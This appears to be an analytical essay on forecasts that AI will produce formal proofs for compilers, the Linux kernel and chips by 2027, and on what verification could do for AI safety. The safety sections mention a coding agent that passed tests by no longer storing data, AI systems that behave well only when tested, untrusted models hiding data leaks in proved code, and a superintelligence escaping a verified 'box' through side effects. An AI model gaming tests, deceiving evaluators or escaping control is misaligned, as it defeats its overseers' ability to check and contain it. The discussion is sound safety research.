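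The specification is a bigger problem. It would presumably resemble CompCert's theorem, that the compiled program does only what the source program allows, but nobody has fully settled what a C program allows. Suppose the variables x and y are next to each other in memory and both hold 1. A program uses x's address to make a pointer to the location just after x, finds that it equals the address of y, writes 2 through that pointer, and prints y. If it matters which variable a pointer came from, the compiler may assume that this pointer can't change y, and the program may print 1. If pointers are just numbers, the program has to print 2.

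*Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) reports that gcc uses both rules. The stage that does most of the general optimization assumes that a pointer's origin matters, while the stage that produces machine code treats pointers as integers. These rules permit different optimizations, so there may be no single definition of C under which all of gcc is correct. In that case, somebody would have to change gcc before proving all of it correct.

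CompCert is still the nearest result, but it compiles only a subset of C. *The Future of Compiler Correctness*, an old blog post, rated its output as comparable to gcc's at a low optimization setting. Newer work has automated more of the proof. Chlipala (2026), in *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs*, describes a tool that can take the definition of a compiler for a language new to the tool and prove the compiler correct without hints. It uses e-graphs, which store many equivalent ways of writing an expression, such as 2x and x + x, so that the tool can explore them all efficiently. But Clang and gcc are millions of lines of C++, which somebody would have to turn into a suitable definition before using the tool on them.

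An easier goal is translation validation, in which a tool proves after each compilation that the output matches its source, rather than proving that the compiler is right for every program. Someone who compiles a program this way gets nearly all the benefit of a compiler proved correct. Doing this for clang would not strictly prove that clang is correct, but people might well announce it as such a proof.

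Meeting the stricter reading by the end of 2027 would require choosing rules for C and C++ (whose standard runs to about 2,000 pages), fixing every bug that makes the compilers produce wrong code, and proving all the optimizations for at least one processor. It helps that a compiler reads files, writes a file and stops, like the programs that AI has verified most successfully. A proof for C alone, at one optimization setting and for one processor, seems likely by the deadline, but 80% looks much too high for a proof of everything that clang and gcc compile.

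### Linux without memory errors

Linux has about 40 million lines of code, but most of them support particular hardware, and any one build leaves most of them out. Even a build with a tenth of the code would be about 600 times as long as xv6, the small system that Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified in 102 days. At their rough cost of $17 per line, verifying 4 million lines would cost about $70 million, though the cost per line could rise with size.

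The specification requires that the kernel never use memory it shouldn't, for any sequence of program requests, network packets and device signals. The processor and operating system catch many bad accesses by ordinary programs, which then crash. The kernel can write almost anywhere, so a bad write may go unnoticed. The specification therefore has to define which bytes each part of the kernel may use at each moment. Suppose one processor core frees the memory for a network packet while another core is still reading it. Both use valid addresses, and the only error is that the second core no longer has a right to that memory.

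The xv6 proof relies on locks to protect shared data, but Linux often avoids locks for speed. In a technique called read-copy-update, a core changes data by making a new copy, and other cores may go on reading the old one. The kernel frees the old copy only once all those readers have finished. A proof has to track which cores might still be reading each piece of data shared this way.

OpenNET reports that Claude proved the kernel's zlib code follows its published standard. This is the closest an AI-written proof has come to covering Linux itself. The zlib code is a self-contained calculation, and no comparable proof covers the scheduler, the file systems or the drivers. Many devices write directly to memory, so a proof about their drivers also needs either a model of each device or hardware that restricts where devices can write.

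Irving cautions that Linux can be proved free of memory errors but not of denial-of-service attacks. A program can make a machine unusable without any memory error, for instance by starting new processes until no resources are left. A theorem that ruled this out would be false, because it would require a limit on the time and resources every request could use, and Linux does not guarantee such a limit in general.

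The proof would also cover only one version of Linux, and a new release comes out every nine or ten weeks with more than 10,000 changes. An AI company could freeze one version and one configuration, repair the bugs it found, and prove the result free of memory errors. That would be a great achievement and would arguably satisfy Irving's forecast, but most users would be running a different version or configuration. The forecast seems reasonable for a frozen build with few drivers, but too optimistic for the kernel of an ordinary desktop system.

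### An entire chip

Hardware has an advantage over C because its designers have better specifications to work from. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod list rigorous definitions of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets among the field's successes, along with the verification of parts of x86 processors in the theorem prover ACL2. Hardware companies already use formal verification, since mistakes in silicon are harder to patch than mistakes in software.

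So far they have mostly used it on parts of a design and relied on simulation with random inputs for the whole. Verifying even one part can be demanding. In 2023, proving the correctness of one design for dividing double-precision numbers took 7.5 hours of running time, after engineers had broken the problem into smaller pieces. AI provers are moving into this area too. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, reports that Harmonic now uses Aristotle on hardware as well as software, and that a start-up is formalizing the low-level language of NVIDIA's graphics processors in Lean.

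The leading chips contain more than 100 billion transistors, but the difficulty of verifying a chip depends more on how many different blocks it has, since many copies of one block need only one proof. Besides its processor cores, a phone chip has memory controllers, graphics, a camera processor and circuits that manage power. An instruction-set definition describes few of these, so someone would have to write a specification for each of the others and for how the blocks communicate.

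A chip can also meet its specification and still be insecure. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, read secrets by measuring the side effects of work that a processor had started and then discarded. The affected processors gave the results their instruction-set specifications required, but those specifications did not cover timing.

Irving's chip forecast may be the most likely of the three to come true, because "an entire chip" could be a simple microcontroller. It is also the hardest to check, because a company could finish the proof by the end of 2027 and never publish it, or announce success without showing what it had proved.

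### The case for speed

The argument for early dates runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems can already write proofs of about the length these targets need.
2. The programs they verify are getting larger and more realistic every few months.
3. Some important specifications are short, like "no memory errors", or already exist, like those for instruction sets.
4. At least one rich organisation will want to pay for such a proof.

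If all four are right, a single well-funded team could produce at least some of Irving's proofs by the deadline.

Progress during 2026 supports the second premise well. In February, Klaus and colleagues reported an AI proof of two theorems about a short Rust function, and by November AI agents had proved security properties of Signal's machine code. Leip's team needed only about six weeks for its x86 proof, although the theorem assumes, among other things, that Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory.

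Proof length is a less reliable guide. Anthropic's 180 million lines of proof cover 239 separate entry points, so no single argument had to span all of them. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is better evidence because its 13 million lines support one conclusion, but the agents were following a published proof. Nobody has published an argument that Linux is free of memory errors, and the current version almost certainly isn't, so the agents would have to repair the kernel while verifying it.

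Security gives companies and governments a reason to pay for verification. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that attackers with AI will find bugs faster than defenders can patch them, and calls proof "the last patch you need". Galois sells verification, and proving one property doesn't end patching for the others, but the argument about attackers is strong.

There may be demand for everyday use as well. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests. If an agent has to prove that the database keeps what users put in it, developers can let the agent try much bolder changes. Attempting proofs may also help before any are complete. *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (Backlist, 2026) reports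 that Category Labs, the company behind the Monad blockchain client, found that AI models often missed bugs in ordinary review but caught them when asked to construct Rocq proofs about the same C++ code.

### The case for delay

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod give the best argument for later dates, though they offer no forecast. Many of the formal definitions that large proofs depend on, including a well-tested definition of C, don't exist in a usable form. Each of those that do exist took a large research group many years. The definitions also have to fit together, and researchers usually find out whether they do only when they try to connect two proofs.

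Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* similarly points out that researchers have already written dozens of incompatible formal models of C, memory and concurrency. As a result, a theorem about a program in one system often can't be combined with a theorem about its compiler in another.

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod say the incentives are also wrong. No single company controls the definition of C or would gain enough from improving it, and academic grants are too small and too short. They think a big step forward would take hundreds of millions of dollars, which is tiny compared with spending on AI. AI companies are also hiring away the researchers who know how to do the work.

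The claim that each definition takes many years is the weakest part of this argument, because the examples predate AI agents that could do most of the labour. Claude and Breitner produced the verified kernel con-leche in eleven weeks. AI could also write translations between the incompatible definitions that Galois complains about. The need for agreement is harder to remove. An AI system can write ten definitions of C in a week, but compiler developers, processor companies and C programmers still have to accept one of them.

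A company that only wants a proof to exist doesn't need agreement on a definition of C. It can choose its own or work directly on machine code. There is therefore much more reason to expect delays to audited proofs and routine use than to the results Irving forecasts, except for the compilers, which need a definition of C.

Routine use is also limited to what developers can specify, and better provers won't change that. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a clear job that engineers can specify, and a user interface to the seat, which has no formula for being good. Developers could prove some facts about an interface, such as that a button always responds, but much of what makes it right couldn't be stated as a theorem.

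### Events that would separate the two cases

The deadline for Irving's forecasts is about 13 months away, but some smaller results should show earlier which case is closer to the truth.

| By | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | No-crash proofs for 100 libraries on x86, loaded dynamically with glibc | Shows that AI can handle the machines and settings most people use |
| June 2027 | A proof that one complete driver or file system in a released version of Linux has no memory errors on several cores | Tests the hard part of the Linux target on a small scale |
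| June 2027 | A proof that clang or gcc compiles C correctly for one processor at one optimization setting | Requires a definition of C that a real compiler satisfies |
| End of 2027 | A hardware company publishes the specification and proof for a whole chip, and outsiders recheck them | Makes the chip forecast possible to score |
| End of 2027 | Two organisations connect their separate proofs about C code using one definition of C | Would count against the claim that agreement is the bottleneck |
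| End of 2028 | The Linux or LLVM project rejects changes that break a proof | Measures routine use much better than a language ranking |

Missing the June dates would count against Irving's forecasts, but not decisively. The first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed, and then one succeeded in less than two weeks, so a project of this kind can look stuck until shortly before it succeeds. Routine use is much less likely to come that suddenly, because the maintainers of Linux or LLVM would have to trust the specifications, learn what to do when a proof fails, and accept slower releases whenever nobody can repair a proof in time.

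## What could mature verification tools do for AI safety?

People who hope formal verification will make AI safer often conflate three uses. The first is to harden the software everyone depends on so that neither human attackers nor AI systems can break into it. The second is to check code written by untrusted AI systems. The third and most ambitious is to prove that an AI system itself will do no harm. Progress in 2025 and 2026 has helped much more with proofs about software than with proofs about AI systems.

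### Hardening shared software

A trained AI model is mostly a large collection of numbers called weights. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A model trying to copy itself elsewhere would have to get past many of the same defences as a thief. Those defences are largely ordinary software, such as operating systems, login programs and encryption.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes buildings designed to protect model weights from the most capable governments. Each would have as few features as possible, devices that let data flow in only one direction, and formally verified protocols between its separate parts. The tradeoff would be limited connectivity and software that rarely changes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, partly because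 a proof can rule out an entire class of vulnerabilities, whereas a patch removes one.

AI can also write verified replacements for old software. In November 2026, Verified Garbage (2026) announced an experimental cryptography library that language models had written in assembly language for six kinds of processor. Lean proofs show that the code for each algorithm matches its specification and runs in constant time, meaning its timing doesn't depend on secret data. If it did, an attacker might work out a key by measuring how long encryption takes. The developers say the proofs let them use very complicated assembly code for speed, since nobody has to check it by eye.

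### Checking code from an AI that nobody trusts

The British research agency ARIA is funding teams to build critical software with AI and machine-checked proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes ARIA's call for proposals as saying that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The idea resembles proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets some specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

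Code from a hostile author needs a stricter specification than code from an honest one. Suppose an untrusted model writes a sorting function that returns the right list but also sends a copy to a stranger. This function would satisfy a specification that mentions only the returned list. The specification also has to forbid network access, changes to files and anything else the function has no reason to do, or the programming language has to make them impossible. Even then, the function could leak secrets through its timing unless somebody proves that it can't. A hostile model might look for such gaps, which an honest programmer would be unlikely to exploit, and for bugs in the proof checker.

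### The proposal to prove an AI safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can't give enough confidence in very capable AI systems. Testers may miss a failure, and a deceptive system may behave well only when it detects a test. They want a mathematical guarantee with three components:

- A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world.
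- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For a self-driving car, the world model would include roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification might be a ranked set of driving rules. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide.

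| Component | An intermediate level | The highest level |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalize | Everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

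The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 per step guarantees only about a 37% chance of getting all 1,000 steps right. Guaranteeing a 99% chance would require an error rate of about 1 in 100,000.

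People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of actions each person might take and requiring the proof to cover all of them. If the range includes everything a pedestrian could do, such as jumping in front of a car, no proof can show that a moving car will never hit a pedestrian. But if the range leaves out jumping, the proof doesn't cover cases where someone jumps.

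Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, proposing that powerful hardware refuse to run any program that lacks a proof of safety, with similar checks on drones, DNA synthesizers and chip factories. They call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue that because computers have finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful enough AI may find a way to do so. This is right in principle, but the shortest proof might be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

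### Where the proposals rely on AI to write proofs

Both proposals assume that AI will do the work of proving software correct. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that the two hard steps in producing proof-carrying code were writing the code and proving it correct. They noted that AI had already proved 82.6% of the theorems in one formal library, and expected it soon to prove facts about programs much faster and better than was then possible. People would stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proofs about even simple software took too much specialist labour, but that AI might automate much of it. They thought a full solution might be possible "in the coming years".

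This assumption has held up well, but the AI provers lack a safeguard that Dalrymple and colleagues suggested, which was to train a system only on mathematics and computer science and let it interact only with a theorem prover. Such a system would know little about the outside world and have little opportunity to seek power. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the no-crash theorems instead ran Claude, a general-purpose model.

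Tegmark and Omohundro's second assumption, that AI can extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, has much less support. They wanted AI to do this because they considered neural networks too messy to verify. The large verification projects of 2026 dealt with parsers, kernels and encryption, which were ordinary code from the start. Tegmark and Omohundro worried that an AI might need to reach AGI before it could turn all its own knowledge into code, which could be too late. They hoped that a second AI could do it by studying the first one's network.

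### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Doubts about proving an AI safe predate both proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revised their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories seem completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the AI to stay within those domains.

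Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, and somebody has to connect those symbols to the world. For example, engineers formally checked software on the Perseverance lander before it reached Mars in 2021. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

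Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Researchers had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would need about 1.4 million petabytes. Other harms are hard even to define. A genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people, so a proof that a chatbot never misinforms anyone would need a definition of "misinform" that covers such cases.

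Dickson also doubts that users could check a guarantee in deployment. Even if a DNA synthesizer came with a valid proof, its buyer would have to confirm that the machine matched the one in the proof, down to its circuits. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on.

### The replies

Omohundro replies that the DNA proposal was never to predict which sequences are dangerous. A biosafety board would draw up a list of allowed sequences, and a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the machine would refuse everything else. The theorem is then roughly:

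for every requested sequence s, the machine makes s only if s is on the list

This needs no simulation of the human body. The board could still make a mistake, someone might combine allowed pieces into something dangerous, and an attacker might physically bypass the gatekeeper. But the theorem about the gatekeeper's software looks similar to theorems AI has already proved.

Dalrymple and colleagues had also named narrower targets from the start, including computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time. Dickson's criticism is much weaker against these targets than against a proof that an AI will never harm anyone.

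They also give two answers to the general objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. The first answer is right, but the second is weaker, because an AI with a dangerous plan has to predict only what that plan will do, while a proof of safety has to cover every harmful thing the AI might do.

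In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro adds that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified, rather than try to verify existing ones. He concedes that the transition may involve "great hardship and loss of life".

### What the progress of 2025 and 2026 has changed

Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but expected little help with modelling before superintelligence arrived. That now looks too pessimistic for computers, since AI systems have helped write formal models of processors and programming languages. Developers can easily test these models against the actual systems millions of times. Nobody can test a model of the human body that way, and none of the recent proofs makes biology or society easier to model.

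Dickson also argued that proofs about drones or DNA machines would be so valuable that examples would already exist if they were remotely practical. In 2024, the same argument would have counted against no-crash proofs for ordinary C libraries, but Claude has since produced 239 of them. The lack of examples is therefore weaker evidence than it was that such proofs are impractical, at least for the software inside these machines.

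The objection about chatbots has weakened too. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a company commits to a particular model and then proves cryptographically that each response came from it. Each proof covers one response, whereas a Lean proof can cover every run of a program. FlashProve could stop a company or an attacker from secretly substituting another model. But a harmful model could also have a valid proof of identity, and the method doesn't help the buyer of a DNA synthesizer.

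ARIA funds a project called Keystone that aims to verify the software that runs language models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* points out that this software has an unusually clean specification, because a model's weights and the preceding text determine the calculation for the next token. Fast implementations use many shortcuts, and the goal is to prove that they still compute the same function. Success would show that the computer ran the model correctly, but a correctly run model could still give dangerous advice.

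Dickson's main objection therefore still applies to broad claims about harm. The US standards agency NIST (2026) reports a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI, and presents it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Developers would still need to monitor and update their systems even if they verified every gatekeeper, because the model behind the gatekeeper could behave in ways that no specification covered.

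### A middle position

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, rejects trying to prove that an AI is "correct", because human values are too vague to specify and a powerful AI would exploit any flaw in the specification. Dougherty also considers proofs about neural networks themselves a dead end. In 2024, researchers tried this on tiny versions of the networks behind language models, and the computation their proofs required grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width. At that rate, a network 100 times as wide would require almost a million times as much computation.

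Dougherty instead supports hardening infrastructure and putting untrusted AI systems in a verified "box". An AI in the box can affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification written by the AI's overseers. A superintelligence could probably still escape, for example through physical side effects that the proof doesn't cover. Dougherty is betting that AI will become superhuman at writing proofs before it becomes dangerous enough to escape, so the box will be useful for a while. The results of 2026 fit the first half of that bet.

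On this view, verification is one imperfect layer of defence among several. This seems the most defensible of the three positions, because it relies on AI for proofs, where AI has done well, and doesn't need a model of the whole world. Its main weakness is a shortage of specifications. Dougherty cites Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* on this point and expects the box to work best for pure functions, which only turn inputs into outputs. Many tasks that companies want agents to do, such as sending emails or changing a database, do more than that.

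### Finding flaws and proving their absence

Anthropic argues that standard defences against cyberattacks are no longer enough, because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable bugs, and its developers have an independent 99% chance of fixing each one before an attacker finds it. The chance that they fix all 100 in time is only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and an attacker may need just one. A proof can rule out all such bugs, including those nobody has found, provided that its specification and its model of the machine are right.

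The same tools can help attackers. A failed attempt to prove that a program never crashes can point to a real bug, and anyone can attempt such a proof on open-source code. Maintainers can use the results to fix bugs, but an attacker who runs the tool first may be able to use those bugs to break in.

A verified box can help control AI systems only if developers install it before they run models that could break out of an unverified one. Developers wouldn't have to wait for the proof about Linux that Irving forecasts, because the box could use a much smaller kernel that already has a proof, such as seL4. The AI's overseers would still have to write specifications for its tasks.
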